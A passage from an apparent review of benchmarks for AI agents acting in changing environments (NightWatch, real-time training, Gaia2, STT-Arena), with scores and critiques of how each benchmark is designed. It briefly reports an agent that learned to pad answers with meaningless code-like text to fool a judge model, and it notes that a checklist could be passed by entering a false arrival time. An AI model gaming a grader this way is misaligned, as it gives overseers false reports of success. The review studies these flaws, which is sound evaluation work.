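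With the larger of two main agents, success on the 49 tasks rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, averaged over three runs. This gain is uncertain because it amounts to about two tasks per run, and the scores varied by four or five points from run to run. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary loop inside NightWatch's controller, it scored 33.3%, so runs of much the same design can differ by more than the reported gain. The smaller main agent scored 34.7% both with and without NightWatch.

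There is better evidence that the system catches outdated clicks. When Su and colleagues stopped it from cancelling clicks, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. On OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark whose screens mostly stay still, NightWatch cut the share of steps with stale actions from 17.4% to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. Many stale actions on those desktops were apparently harmless or easy to correct, so a count of stale actions is not a substitute for a success rate.

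A watcher that reacts to every screen change can lower an agent's score. PUSV, an earlier method, compares the pixels around the target just before each click and asks the agent to decide again if they differ. On DynaCU-Bench it scored below the ordinary loop with both agents. Su and colleagues attribute this to harmless dashboard refreshes, which a pixel comparison can't distinguish from changes that matter.

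NightWatch also can't help when the screen changes faster than the main agent can generate an action. Each interruption restarts the reasoning from the current screen, which is also out of date by the time the next click is ready.

### Training under a running clock

Most agents learn in environments that wait for them to act, which may be one reason they perform poorly when the environment keeps changing. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Snake and Frogger that advance every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens. These steps are much shorter than those in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, lasting one to eight seconds at 20 milliseconds per token.

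The training differed from the usual method in three ways. The games kept moving during training. New observations entered the context while the model was still reasoning, so it could revise its plan before acting. The games also started slow, at 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually sped up.

The table shows how often agents won a version of Frogger that they had not seen in training, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back.

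| Training | 400 tokens | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 49.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| With a forced answer every step | 97.2% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Real-time training | 94.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 69.3% |

Schneider and colleagues also sorted the losses into real-time errors, where the frog is hit while the model is still reasoning, and logic errors, where the model moves the frog into danger. Every loss by the agent that learned in a waiting game was a real-time error. The agent with a forced answer always moved in time but often moved badly. Under the fastest clock, the agent with real-time training lost 19.0% of games to real-time errors and 11.7% to logic errors.

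If a benchmark reported only wins, the first two agents' scores at 100 tokens or fewer would be closer to each other than to the third's, and readers would not see that the two need different fixes. The same distinction would be useful for tool-using agents. If a fare rises before the agent books, readers can tell from the transcript and event log together whether it chose the wrong flight from current data or the right flight too late.

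Adding the training changes one at a time suggests what each contributes. In Snake, on the kinds of task used in training, the agent trained in a game that waited for it earned 16% of the possible reward at 200 tokens per step. Training in a game that kept moving raised this to 56%, and also showing the agent new observations while it reasoned raised it to 94%. At 50 tokens per step, the new observations added only 5 percentage points, while the gradual speed-up added 25. New observations seem to help mainly when the model has enough time to use them.

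AgileThinker did poorly in these games, earning about 18% of the reward on tasks absent from training. This doesn't contradict the results of Wen and colleagues, who used much larger models and gave them thousands of tokens per step. Schneider and colleagues built their version from the 4-billion-parameter model trained in a game that waits for the model to act. At the shortest step length, even a few sentences of reasoning take several steps.

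Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model in two-dimensional games. Their method also needs a world whose speed the trainer can set, which would be possible in a simulated shop but not on a live airline website.

### Seconds or tokens

Measuring time in seconds or in tokens can change which agent performs best. Ma and colleagues, Aggarwal and Welleck, and Su and colleagues use seconds, while the Real-Time Reasoning Gym and Schneider and colleagues mainly use tokens.

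Suppose two agents each generate 2,000 tokens before booking a flight, one at 10 milliseconds per token and the other at 40, and another customer buys the last cheap seat after 60 seconds. If the environment measures time in seconds, the first agent books after 20 seconds and gets the seat, while the second arrives after 80 seconds and misses it. If it measures time in tokens generated, both agents reach the booking at the same moment and get the same result. The small Qwen model's victory in *Detective* depended on generating text faster than the larger models, an advantage it would have lost if time had been measured in tokens.

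A token clock also leaves out the time tools take unless the designer adds an allowance for it. A 50-second search would advance the clock only by the few dozen tokens of the call. This matters little in Snake, which has no slow tools, but in many practical tasks the agent spends much of its time waiting for tools.

Model families divide text into tokens differently, so one may need more tokens than another to write the same sentence. Wen and colleagues warn that this may make comparisons between models in their Gym unfair, and they intend the Gym for comparing ways of building an agent from the same models.

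Time in seconds reflects what a user experiences, but it depends on hardware, servers and networks as well as the agent. Ma and colleagues ran the Qwen models on eight Nvidia H200 processors with 16 requests in parallel. A different number of parallel requests would probably change each model's speed, and the speed of a closed model such as GPT-5.1 depends on servers that the evaluators don't control. Aggarwal and Welleck kept the median time between sending an action and receiving the new screenshot below 50 milliseconds by connecting each agent directly to its own game. Otherwise, a busy network could make an agent lose a game that it had played correctly.

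The token clock is clearly more repeatable than a real clock. If a model generates the same text twice, the game is in the same state at every step, on any hardware. With a real clock, the same text may arrive before an event in one run and after it in the next.

A designer can get most of the benefits of both by extending the simulated clock used in *DynaWeave*, which adds a fixed duration D(a) for each action a. If the model generates N tokens before the action, the new time is

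c′ = c + αN + D(a)

where α is a stated number of seconds per token for that model. Events that fall within the generation time take effect before the action does. A fast model then keeps its advantage, slow tools cost time, and a busy server doesn't affect the result. The rate α has to appear next to the score, because it will change whenever the provider changes its hardware. Evaluators can also rerun the tasks with several values of α to find out how fast a model would have to be before it stopped losing the seat. With α = 0, the world waits for the model again, and the gap between that score and the others is an estimate of what its slowness costs.

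## Events that arrive while the agent works

Much of the evidence that slow generation harms an agent comes from small games. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests the same problem on a simulated smartphone. The agent reads email, sends messages and books cabs while other people keep writing to the phone's owner. The phone's clock runs while the model generates text. But the designers still decide what happens on the phone and when, because the whole world is simulated.

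### Apps, events and a running clock

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform from Meta that Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues describe in *ARE* (2025). A world on this platform consists of apps, each with its own data and tools, and the designers mark each tool as either read-only or able to change data. Gaia2's world is a simulated smartphone with 101 tools across 12 apps, including email, chats, a calendar, shopping and cabs. The benchmark uses ten versions of the phone, each with a different fictional owner and at least 400,000 tokens of contacts, messages and other content.

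Everything that happens on the phone is an event, whether the agent sends a message or a scheduled email arrives. Designers can schedule an event for a fixed time or for some time after another event. They arrange the events in a dependency graph, so that an event happens only after all the events it depends on. For instance, a friend's reply can depend on the agent having written to the friend. Some events also have a condition, so that a ride cancellation, for example, happens only if the agent has booked a ride.

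The agent learns about outside events through tool results and notifications. Before each step, the scaffold adds any new notifications to the model's context. In an example from *ARE*, a user wants the agent to forward a streaming password to their father as soon as their mother sends it. The agent asks her in the chat app and looks for her answer there, but she replies by email. When it gets a notification of the email, the agent stops searching the chats and forwards the password.

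If a model takes 40 seconds to generate a call, the phone's clock advances by 40 seconds, and any event scheduled for that interval takes place. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, nothing can arrive while the agent is choosing its next call. In the phone simulation, the agent can also call tools that wait for a set time or until the next notification. During a wait, the simulation skips from event to event, so a wait of several hours takes little real time. The clock stops when the agent reports back to the user and restarts when a new message or event begins the next turn.

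Most changes in Gaia2 affect the phone's data, but one group of tasks also alters the tools. Apart from general limits on run length, timing counts toward the grade only in tasks that require an action at a particular moment.

### Three minutes to order a cab

In one task, the user asks the agent to message each colleague they are meeting that day and find out who is supposed to order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The reference solution places the order 180 seconds after the messages. The grader accepts an order up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

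The table shows how two invented agents handle this task. Both make the same calls, but one needs 3 seconds to generate each call and the other needs 30. For simplicity, the user is meeting two colleagues, one call is enough to find them in the calendar, the tools respond instantly, and the three minutes start with the second message.

| Step | 3 seconds per call | 30 seconds per call |
|---|---|---|
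| Reads the calendar | 0:03 | 0:30 |
| Messages the first colleague | 0:06 | 1:00 |
| Messages the second colleague | 0:09 | 1:30 |
| Starts a three-minute wait | 0:12 | 2:00 |
| Finishes waiting | 3:12 | 5:00 |
| Orders the cab | 3:15 | 5:30 |
| Accepted time for the order | 3:04–3:34 | 4:25–4:55 |

The slow agent understands the task correctly but orders the cab 35 seconds too late. An agent has to generate one call to start the three-minute wait and another to order the cab. If each call takes g seconds to generate, the order comes 180 + 2g seconds after the second message, so an agent that waits the full three minutes succeeds only if g is 12.5 or less.

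The slow agent could compensate by waiting for only two minutes. It would then finish waiting at 4:00 and order the cab at 4:30, exactly on time. To do this, it would need to know how long its own calls take, which it could learn by checking the time on the phone.

Even then, the agent's information could go out of date. Suppose it starts generating an order for a cab at 4:00, and at 4:10 a colleague writes that she has already booked one. The agent sees the notification only at its next step, after it has booked a second cab. The fast agent also has such a gap, but it lasts 3 seconds instead of 30.

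In other Time tasks, the agent must repeat an action, such as deleting new emails every minute, or react to an event, such as buying a product as soon as it becomes available. The annotators designed all of them to fit within five minutes.

### How the verifier judges a run

For each scenario, annotators write a reference solution that contains only the actions that change the phone's data or send a message. The agent can read anything without a penalty, although each reading takes time on the phone's clock. The verifier first checks that the agent used each writing tool exactly as many times as the reference does. In the cab task, with two colleagues, the agent must send two chat messages, order one cab and report once to the user.

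The verifier then tries to match each reference action with one of the agent's, using four criteria:

- Consistency: the two actions must be equivalent. Details such as the recipient of a message must be identical, while a language model judges whether free text means the same thing.
- Causality: an action must come after the actions it depends on. The agent may message its colleagues in either order, but must do so before ordering the cab.
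- Timing: where the task sets a time, the action must fall within the accepted window.
- Completeness: every action in the reference must have a match.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They compared it with a language model that received the criteria and all the agent's actions and judged each run unaided. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

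| Method | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the method accepted. Together with the agreement rates, these figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were successes, and that the model judge alone accepted roughly 100 failed runs while the verifier accepted only one or two. The verifier also worked with other judges, with agreement of 0.96 when either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the text comparisons.

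When Meta's researchers used verdicts from an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless code-like text that led the judge to accept them. They stopped this by adding a check on message style.

The verifier checks each change, so it catches errors that end-state grading would miss. If an agent puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects it, the run fails even though the final calendar is right. Froger and colleagues see this as an advantage because the temporary mistake could matter for safety.

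The same strictness can penalize a sensible recovery when the environment changes during a run. Suppose the slow agent sees its colleague's message after ordering the second cab, then cancels that cab. The cancellation is an extra write, so unless the reference includes it, the run fails just as it would if the agent had left both cabs booked. The verifier also accepts only one set of writes per task, so an agent that sends the right text through the Messages app fails if the reference uses Chats.

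### Results by split

Gaia2 has 800 core scenarios, divided into five splits of 160 each. Execution requires a series of changes, such as updating the ages of certain contacts, and Search requires combining information from several apps. In Ambiguity, the agent has to notice that a request is impossible or unclear. Adaptability and Time involve outside events and deadlines. Two more splits, Noise and Agent2Agent, each reuse 160 of the core scenarios under harder conditions, bringing the total to 1,120.

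The table gives the percentage of successful runs for seven of the configurations that Froger and colleagues tested, with three runs per scenario. The labels "high", "low" and "minimal" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons. The overall score is the average of the seven splits.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
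| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
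| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |

Most of the standard errors are about two points or less, so small gaps, such as the one between the top two models on Adaptability, are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The Adaptability split tests whether an agent can revise a finished plan after news of a change, which is narrower than its name suggests. In a typical scenario, the agent arranges a property viewing with a friend and reports back to the user. The friend then replies with a different property or time, and the agent has to update the booking. The change always results from something the agent did earlier and comes after the agent has reported back. The default settings also notify the agent of events such as replies and cancelled rides. The agent therefore doesn't have to discover halfway through a task that its information has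 gone out of date. Hui and colleagues designed STT-Arena to test more abrupt disruptions.

An agent can also fail an Adaptability task before anything has changed, because a mistake in the first turn fails the run. The score is in effect the success rate on the first turn multiplied by the success rate on the rest. As a rough illustration, if the first turn were as hard as an Execution task, GPT-5 (high) would have adapted successfully in 58% of the runs that reached the change (40.4 / 69.2), Claude 4 Sonnet in 66%, Kimi K2 in 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45%. The assumption may be wrong, but it puts these models in a very different order from the table. A separate success rate for each turn would show how much of a low score comes from a failure to adapt.

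In the Noise split, each tool call has a 10% chance of failing, some tools have altered names or arguments, and ten irrelevant events, such as new emails, occur on the phone every minute. An agent that makes 20 calls has a 12% chance of having none fail. A slower model also faces more irrelevant events, about 100 if it works for ten minutes compared with about 20 if it works for two.

Froger and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on the same 160 scenarios at four noise levels. It scored 31.2% without noise, 35.0% at the low level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the high level. The first two scores may differ only by chance, but the drop at the high level is too large for that. Noise can't have caused most of the failures at the default level, since the model failed more than two thirds of the runs without it. The Noise score by itself is therefore a poor measure of robustness. The experiment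 increased tool failures and irrelevant events together, so it can't separate their effects.

Agent2Agent replaces each app with a second agent that operates it, which the main agent has to instruct. In the standard test, the same model plays every role. The success rate was 8.5% with Llama 4 Maverick and 29.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. When one model was the main agent and the other ran the apps, the two possible pairings scored 16.2% and 18.3%, so using the stronger model in either role helped.

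### What happens without generation time

GPT-5 (high) had the best overall score but completed no Time tasks in 480 runs. GPT-5 completed 2.3% of them at the "low" setting and 5.2% at "minimal". On Execution tasks the order is reversed, with 69.2% at "high", 52.7% at "low" and 31.9% at "minimal". Because these are settings of one model, the comparison is good evidence that longer reasoning helps GPT-5 when it has enough time and hurts it under a deadline.

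To test whether the model's speed was the cause, Froger and colleagues reran the Time tasks in what they call instant mode. Each action took exactly one second on the phone's clock, however long the model needed to generate it. The tasks and the verifier stayed the same.

| Model | With generation time | Instant mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

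The comparison separates agents that are too slow from agents that misunderstand the task. GPT-5 (high) never succeeded with the normal clock, so every task it completed in instant mode was one it could handle but had been too slow to finish. In the cab example, the slow agent would pass in instant mode because its order would come 182 seconds after the second message.

Slowness doesn't explain the rest of the failures. GPT-5 (high) still failed 65.6% of runs in instant mode, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 73.3%. An agent might misread the instruction, forget to wait, react to a misleading event that the annotators included, or put the wrong detail in a message. The two scores don't show how common each error was. Slow inference explains GPT-5 (high)'s failures on about a third of the tasks. The result therefore only partly supports the interpretation in Froger and colleagues' slides for an April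 2026 conference talk, which is that models have the reasoning ability for such tasks but fail because inference is slow.

In instant mode, few messages arrive during a one-second call, so the agent also acts on outdated information less often. Some of the gain may come from this instead of from meeting deadlines. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing an agent, because a faster model would have both advantages.

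The choice of clock also affects the overall scores. If the Time column used the instant scores and everything else stayed the same, GPT-5 (high)'s overall score would rise from 42.1 to 47.0 and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 34.8 to 37.5, widening the gap between them from 7.3 to 9.5 points.

Froger and colleagues recommend agents that respond quickly when a task is urgent and think longer when there is time. Their results show why this would be useful, but not that the tested models could adapt this way if asked. Ma and colleagues' experiments with time budgets suggest that models often can't.

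More reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% on Time with its thinking mode and 8.1% without it. According to the *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* (2025), models that write more at each step can need fewer steps because their tool calls are more effective, which sometimes shortens the whole run.

### Serving speed and outages

The speed that Gaia2 measures depends partly on the company that serves the model. By default, the phone's clock pauses while the scaffold waits for the model's response, then jumps forward by the time the response took. The evaluators measure this time on their own computer, so it includes network delay as well as generation. In the cab task, an agent that takes 12 seconds per call passes and one that takes 13 fails, so a provider could change whether a model passes by changing its hardware.

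The pause exists so that server errors don't count against the model. If a request fails and the scaffold repeats it, only the successful response advances the clock. This makes the results a fairer comparison of models but too favourable a prediction of what users would experience. *ARE* reports that internal real-time tests gave lower scores, largely because providers limited the rate of requests, but it omits those results because nobody could reproduce them.

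Instant mode removes the effects of both the server and long reasoning, so it can't show how much each contributes. Assigning each model a fixed time per token, as with the token clocks discussed earlier, would show how much of the delay comes from the amount of text it generates.

Even with the default clock, repeated runs aren't identical. The platform replays the same events from the same starting state, but response times vary.

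### Which changes the agent hears about

Gaia2's designers can choose among three levels of notification. At the low level, the agent hears only from its user and has to check for everything else. The default medium level adds notifications about events such as new emails and messages, cancelled orders and calendar changes made by other people. The high level adds notifications about events such as new products in the shop.

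This setting can change what the agent has to do to complete a task. In one example from the annotator guidelines, the agent must buy red running shoes as soon as they become available in size 6 for less than $100. At the medium level, the agent gets no notification when the shoes appear, so it has to keep searching the shop instead of waiting for one.

Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds per call, can buy the shoes in one call, and passes if it buys them within 27 seconds of their appearance, the grader's limit for actions that should happen immediately. With a notification, the agent buys them after 20 seconds and passes. Without one, its first search after they appear is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 seconds, and buying them takes another 20 seconds. It passes only if it searches within the first 7 seconds, a 35% chance. Changing the notification level would therefore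 raise its success rate on this task from 35% to 100% without improving the agent's abilities.

The published scores come from the medium level, so they mainly measure how agents respond to changes they are told about. Except in tasks like the one with the shoes, the scores provide little evidence of how often an agent would check for a change that nobody announced. Running the same scenarios at the low level would test this directly.

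### One call at a time

The standard scaffold allows one tool call per step, which makes it harder to do several things in a short time. If the user wants three messages sent at the same moment, an agent that needs 15 seconds per call sends the third one 30 seconds after the first. *ARE* acknowledges that some Time tasks may be impossible with this scaffold. Nobody has reported how many, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Some failures in instant mode may come from the scaffold.

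Froger and colleagues tested a version of the scaffold that lets the model make several calls in one step. The table shows the results on Time tasks with the normal clock.

| Model | One call per step | Parallel calls | Change in average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2% | 2.0% | −3 s |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 9.5% | −8 s |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2% | 6.7% | +23 s |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3% | 1.0% | −207 s |

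None of these changes in success rate is clearly larger than chance. GPT-5 (low) saved almost three and a half minutes per run but didn't do better. A much shorter run can still miss a 30-second window, especially if the agent reasons for a long time just before the time-sensitive action.

Froger and colleagues conclude from these results that the main limits lie in the models, not the scaffold. The test makes it unlikely that parallel calls alone would solve the problem. But it omits GPT-5 (high), which gained the most in instant mode, and it tries only one alternative scaffold. An agent that could keep reasoning while a second, faster model watched for messages, as in AgileThinker, might do better than either version.

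The scaffold also deletes the model's private reasoning after each step. Froger and colleagues did this to treat all models alike, but warn that it may not suit GPT-5 and Claude, which can keep their reasoning between tool calls. A model that loses its reasoning may have to work out the same plan again, which would make it slower and less accurate.

### Scores for newer models

All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. As of June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dated from 30 September 2025, and GPT-5 (high) was still first with 42.1. According to the October 2025 update, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM were waiting for evaluation, but neither was on the leaderboard in June. The score of 0.0% on Time therefore doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

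Submitters run the benchmark and report their own scores, so differences in settings also matter. One user, tshu-w, in *[BENCHMARK BUG] Gaia2*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8% on Execution and 2.3% on Time, compared with the 39.2% and 7.3% that Froger and colleagues found. The user specified a non-standard judge model, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did well as a judge in the verifier test. The user may also have made a mistake in the setup, so the report is weak evidence against the published scores.

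The time limit for a run can also change a score. The leaderboard's sample command sets it at 300 seconds per scenario, while tshu-w used 900. According to *ARE*, even a 30-minute limit lowered the score of GPT-5 (high) by about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search. Anyone who publishes a new Gaia2 result should therefore state the time limit, clock mode, notification level and date.

Researchers were still using Gaia2 in the second half of 2026. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), published in August, extends the Execution, Search, Ambiguity and Adaptability splits to other languages. It leaves Time, Noise and Agent2Agent for later, apparently because the best agents are furthest from mastering those splits even in English. In October, *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) used a set of 128 scenarios that includes Adaptability and Time tasks. Scores on that set aren't directly comparable with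 leaderboard scores, which cover all 1,120 scenarios.

The visual minigames of Aggarwal and Welleck provide better evidence that speed still limits newer models, because GPT-6 Astra did far better when it had pauses to think. Those games often require a reaction within a second or so, whereas Gaia2 usually allows about half a minute, so a model that is far too slow for the minigames could still be fast enough to order the cab.

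## Sudden changes that invalidate a plan

In Gaia2's Adaptability tasks, the agent learns of a change after it has finished its first plan and reported back. In STT-Arena (Spatio-Temporal Tool-Use Arena), which Hui and colleagues released in May 2026, the change comes while the agent is still carrying out its plan. For example, a hotel hold lapses while the agent is arranging the rest of a trip, or a warehouse closes after the agent has reserved stock there. The changes involve time, place or both. In most of the 227 tasks, the agent has to notice that its plan no longer works and find another.

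### Nine kinds of conflict

Each task contains a trigger with a condition and an effect. The condition describes a state of the task, such as a van having left the depot. The effect changes particular fields in the records, such as a clinic's opening hours. Some triggers fire once, when the condition first holds, while others keep applying their effect until the agent meets a recovery condition, such as moving a shipment to another vehicle.

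The data change, but the tools and the user's request stay the same. The agent's speed doesn't affect the score. The agent isn't told about the change, so it finds out from a lookup or a failed action. Hui and colleagues sort the conflicts into nine types.

| Involves | Conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Window expiry | A hotel hold lapses during a long booking |
| Time | Priority reorder | A flight moves to an earlier time and breaks the transfers |
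| Time | Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight |
| Place | Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle moves to another depot |
| Place | Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops all later dispatches |
| Place | Route restriction | New customs rules close a border route |
| Both | Resource shift | High demand draws cars away from residential areas |
| Both | Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts regional stock |
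| Both | Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its time slot because a clock has drifted |

"Spatial" describes the story more than the mechanics, because a vehicle's depot is a database field that the trigger edits just as it would edit a price. The type labels are also inconsistent. The table uses T2 for priority reorder, but in the instructions that Hui and colleagues used to filter candidate tasks, T2 means that something with a time limit has expired. Scores by type are therefore only a rough guide to which changes cause trouble.

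### From a static world to a disrupted task

Hui and colleagues began with user requests from three existing datasets, including API-Bank. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B, kept the requests that needed a persistent world and could plausibly lead a competent agent into a conflict. It then wrote each world as a Python program with records and tools. Model-written calls then tested the tools with valid, invalid and extreme inputs while the worlds were still static.

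Next, the model chose conflict types that suited each world and wrote a blueprint for each task. A blueprint sets out the user's goal, the normal sequence of calls, the trigger, the fields it changes and a way to recover. From the blueprint, the model produced the trigger's code, the starting records, a user request that doesn't hint at the conflict, and a profile for the user simulator.

The tasks have four levels of difficulty. Easy tasks need at most one corrective action, medium tasks need two or three steps of replanning, and hard tasks involve changes that may set off others, so the agent has to rethink the whole plan. Impossible tasks have no valid solution, and the agent should say so.

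Two model-based agents then tested each task. A planning agent wrote a sequence of calls that should lead to the conflict, and a checking agent judged the results. A model then checked the tasks for consistency, and three people reviewed them.

According to Hui and colleagues, the checking agent confirms that the trigger fires at the right time, that it changes the right data and that the original plan then fails. The last check matters most, because a tested agent can pass without adapting if its original plan still works. But the published instructions for the checking agent omit this check. Under those instructions, a task passes if the calls follow the intended workflow, nothing unexpected goes wrong and there is evidence that the trigger fired.

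Yang and colleagues, a team that includes four STT-Arena researchers, describe a stricter check for DynaWeave. They test both the original solution and one adapted to the change. The grader should reject the original and accept the adapted one. Accepting the adapted solution is also evidence that the changed task can be solved. STT-Arena's planning agent, by contrast, is instructed only to reach the conflict and observe what follows.

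### An insulin delivery

In one published example, a medium-level task with a priority-reorder conflict, the agent has to deliver insulin from a distribution hub to a clinic before 8 a.m. on 15 August 2024 and keep it at 8°C or below. The normal plan has six calls: create the shipment, look up the clinic's hours, assign a refrigerated vehicle, plan the route, mark the vehicle as in transit and register the receipt.

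The trigger fires once the vehicle is in transit. In the story, an emergency forces the clinic to close early. The trigger changes the clinic's weekday hours from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. to noon, and moves the end of the shipment's delivery window from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. To recover, the agent should take the first vehicle off the job, create a new shipment and send it by a direct route in a faster vehicle. The blueprint lists eight calls for this, which is a lot for a medium-level task.

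The user simulator plays a logistics coordinator. It may tell the agent that a second vehicle has a faster cooling unit, but it reveals only when asked that the closure order came after the first vehicle left.

The checklist has five questions:

- Does a shipment record for the insulin exist?
- Did the agent assign the shipment to a refrigerated vehicle?
- Does the route include the clinic?
- Did the agent register the receipt before 10 a.m.?
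- Did the delivery respect the clinic's new hours?

Small Python functions check the records for such questions. The published function for the first question returns a pass if the records contain any shipment of the insulin batch, so the original shipment would be enough.

The times in the example don't agree.

| Part of the task | Time on 15 August |
|---|---|
| User's goal in the blueprint | Arrival before 8 a.m. |
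| Clinic's hours after the change | 8 a.m. to noon |
| Delivery window after the change | Ends at 10 a.m. |
| User simulator's profile | Clinic closes at 10 a.m. |
| Checklist | Receipt before 10 a.m. |

The goal asks for delivery before the clinic opens, so an agent that relies on the new hours and delivers at 11 a.m. fails the checklist even though the clinic is open. If the clinic accepts early deliveries, the change doesn't invalidate the original plan, because a vehicle that arrives at 7:45, as the user wanted, also meets the 10 a.m. deadline.

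Hui and colleagues use the example to illustrate how they built the tasks, and the later checks may have corrected or removed it. Still, it suggests that the final set could contain similar contradictions.

The records in the example's world also don't include a clock. The agent supplies the arrival time as an argument to the tool that registers a receipt. If the checklist relies on that value, an agent could meet the 10 a.m. deadline by entering 9:45, whatever route it planned.

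### Changes that wait for a lookup

The instructions for writing triggers put the trigger's code inside a tool that reads data, which in the insulin blueprint is the tool that looks up the clinic's hours. The program checks the trigger's condition only when the agent calls this tool, so if the agent thinks for an hour while the vehicle is on the road, the database still shows a 5 p.m. closing time.

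STT-Arena tests replanning rather than speed. Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models scored substantially higher with their thinking modes on, while a Qwen model scored about the same either way. In Gaia2's Time tasks, where the clock runs during generation, GPT-5 did worse at higher reasoning settings.

The design also makes the label "external" doubtful. In the story, the clinic's closure has nothing to do with the agent, but in the simulation the agent's own lookup triggers it. The world is therefore static in the basic sense that nothing changes unless the agent acts.

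World of Workflows similarly has hidden rules that react to the agent's writes. But an agent there could learn that giving someone a fourth item lowers their security clearance, and plan for it, whereas an agent has no sensible reason to expect that looking up a clinic's hours shortens them. To an agent that can't see the code, the closure looks like an outside event. The clinic results are therefore evidence of how agents respond to unexpected news, but not of how they cope with a world that changes independently of their actions.

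Linking the change to a lookup also means a careless agent may never encounter it. In the normal insulin plan, the agent looks up the clinic's hours before the vehicle leaves, when the trigger's condition doesn't yet hold. The hours change only if the agent looks them up again later.

An agent that doesn't look again can pass every item on the checklist without adapting to anything if it registers the receipt at 9:30 a.m. If it registers the receipt at 3 p.m., it fails, even though the clinic is still open until 5 p.m. in its version of the world. Neither result measures how well the agent replans. The requirement that the planning agent reach the conflict through the normal workflow should have exposed this problem, if it was applied to the blueprint as published.

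*When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of faulty tools, separates such cases by calculating a recovery rate only over the runs in which the agent met the disruption. If 30 of 100 runs fail before the disruption occurs and the agent recovers in 35 of the other 70, the overall score is 35%, but the recovery rate is 50%.

DynaWeave can make the change at a harder moment for the agent. One of its triggers fires just after a lookup finishes, so a hotel room the agent has confirmed as free may be unavailable by its next decision, leaving the agent with outdated information. In the insulin example, by contrast, the lookup that causes the change is also meant to return the new hours.

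Yang and colleagues also change the grader only for events that occurred during a run. If an agent never triggers an event, the grader uses the original checks, which would remove the contradiction in the 3 p.m. case.

### Earlier tests of replanning

Hui and colleagues write that existing dynamic benchmarks emphasize gradual or predictable changes, such as deadlines and streaming data. They name Gaia2, Timely-Eval, the Real-Time Reasoning Gym and TCP. The description fits Timely-Eval, which uses deadlines, but not TCP, whose written problems don't change.

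It doesn't suit Gaia2, in which a friend can suddenly suggest a different property and a cab company can cancel a booked ride. *CostBench* (2025), which appeared six months before STT-Arena, also tests whether agents adapt when sudden events block part of a plan. In their later paper, Yang and colleagues list both Gaia2 and CostBench among benchmarks that test how agents respond when earlier information or plans become invalid.

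STT-Arena places disruptions in the middle of a plan, covers conflicts of time and place in many settings, and includes tasks that a disruption makes impossible.

### Scores on the 227 tasks

Hui and colleagues ran each model three times. The table gives the average percentage of tasks passed in a single attempt for eight of the 20 models they compared with their own. There are 71 easy, 67 medium, 59 hard and 30 impossible tasks, and the overall score counts every task equally.

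| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.78 | 31.34 | 23.73 | 52.22 | 35.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.91 | 29.85 | 24.29 | 52.22 | 34.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.56 | 30.35 | 21.47 | 52.22 | 33.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.21 | 29.85 | 19.77 | 58.89 | 32.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.62 | 27.86 | 15.82 | 63.33 | 32.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.86 | 20.40 | 15.25 | 45.56 | 26.29 |
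| Kimi K2.5 | 25.35 | 13.43 | 14.12 | 37.78 | 19.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.72 | 13.43 | 7.34 | 6.67 | 12.92 |

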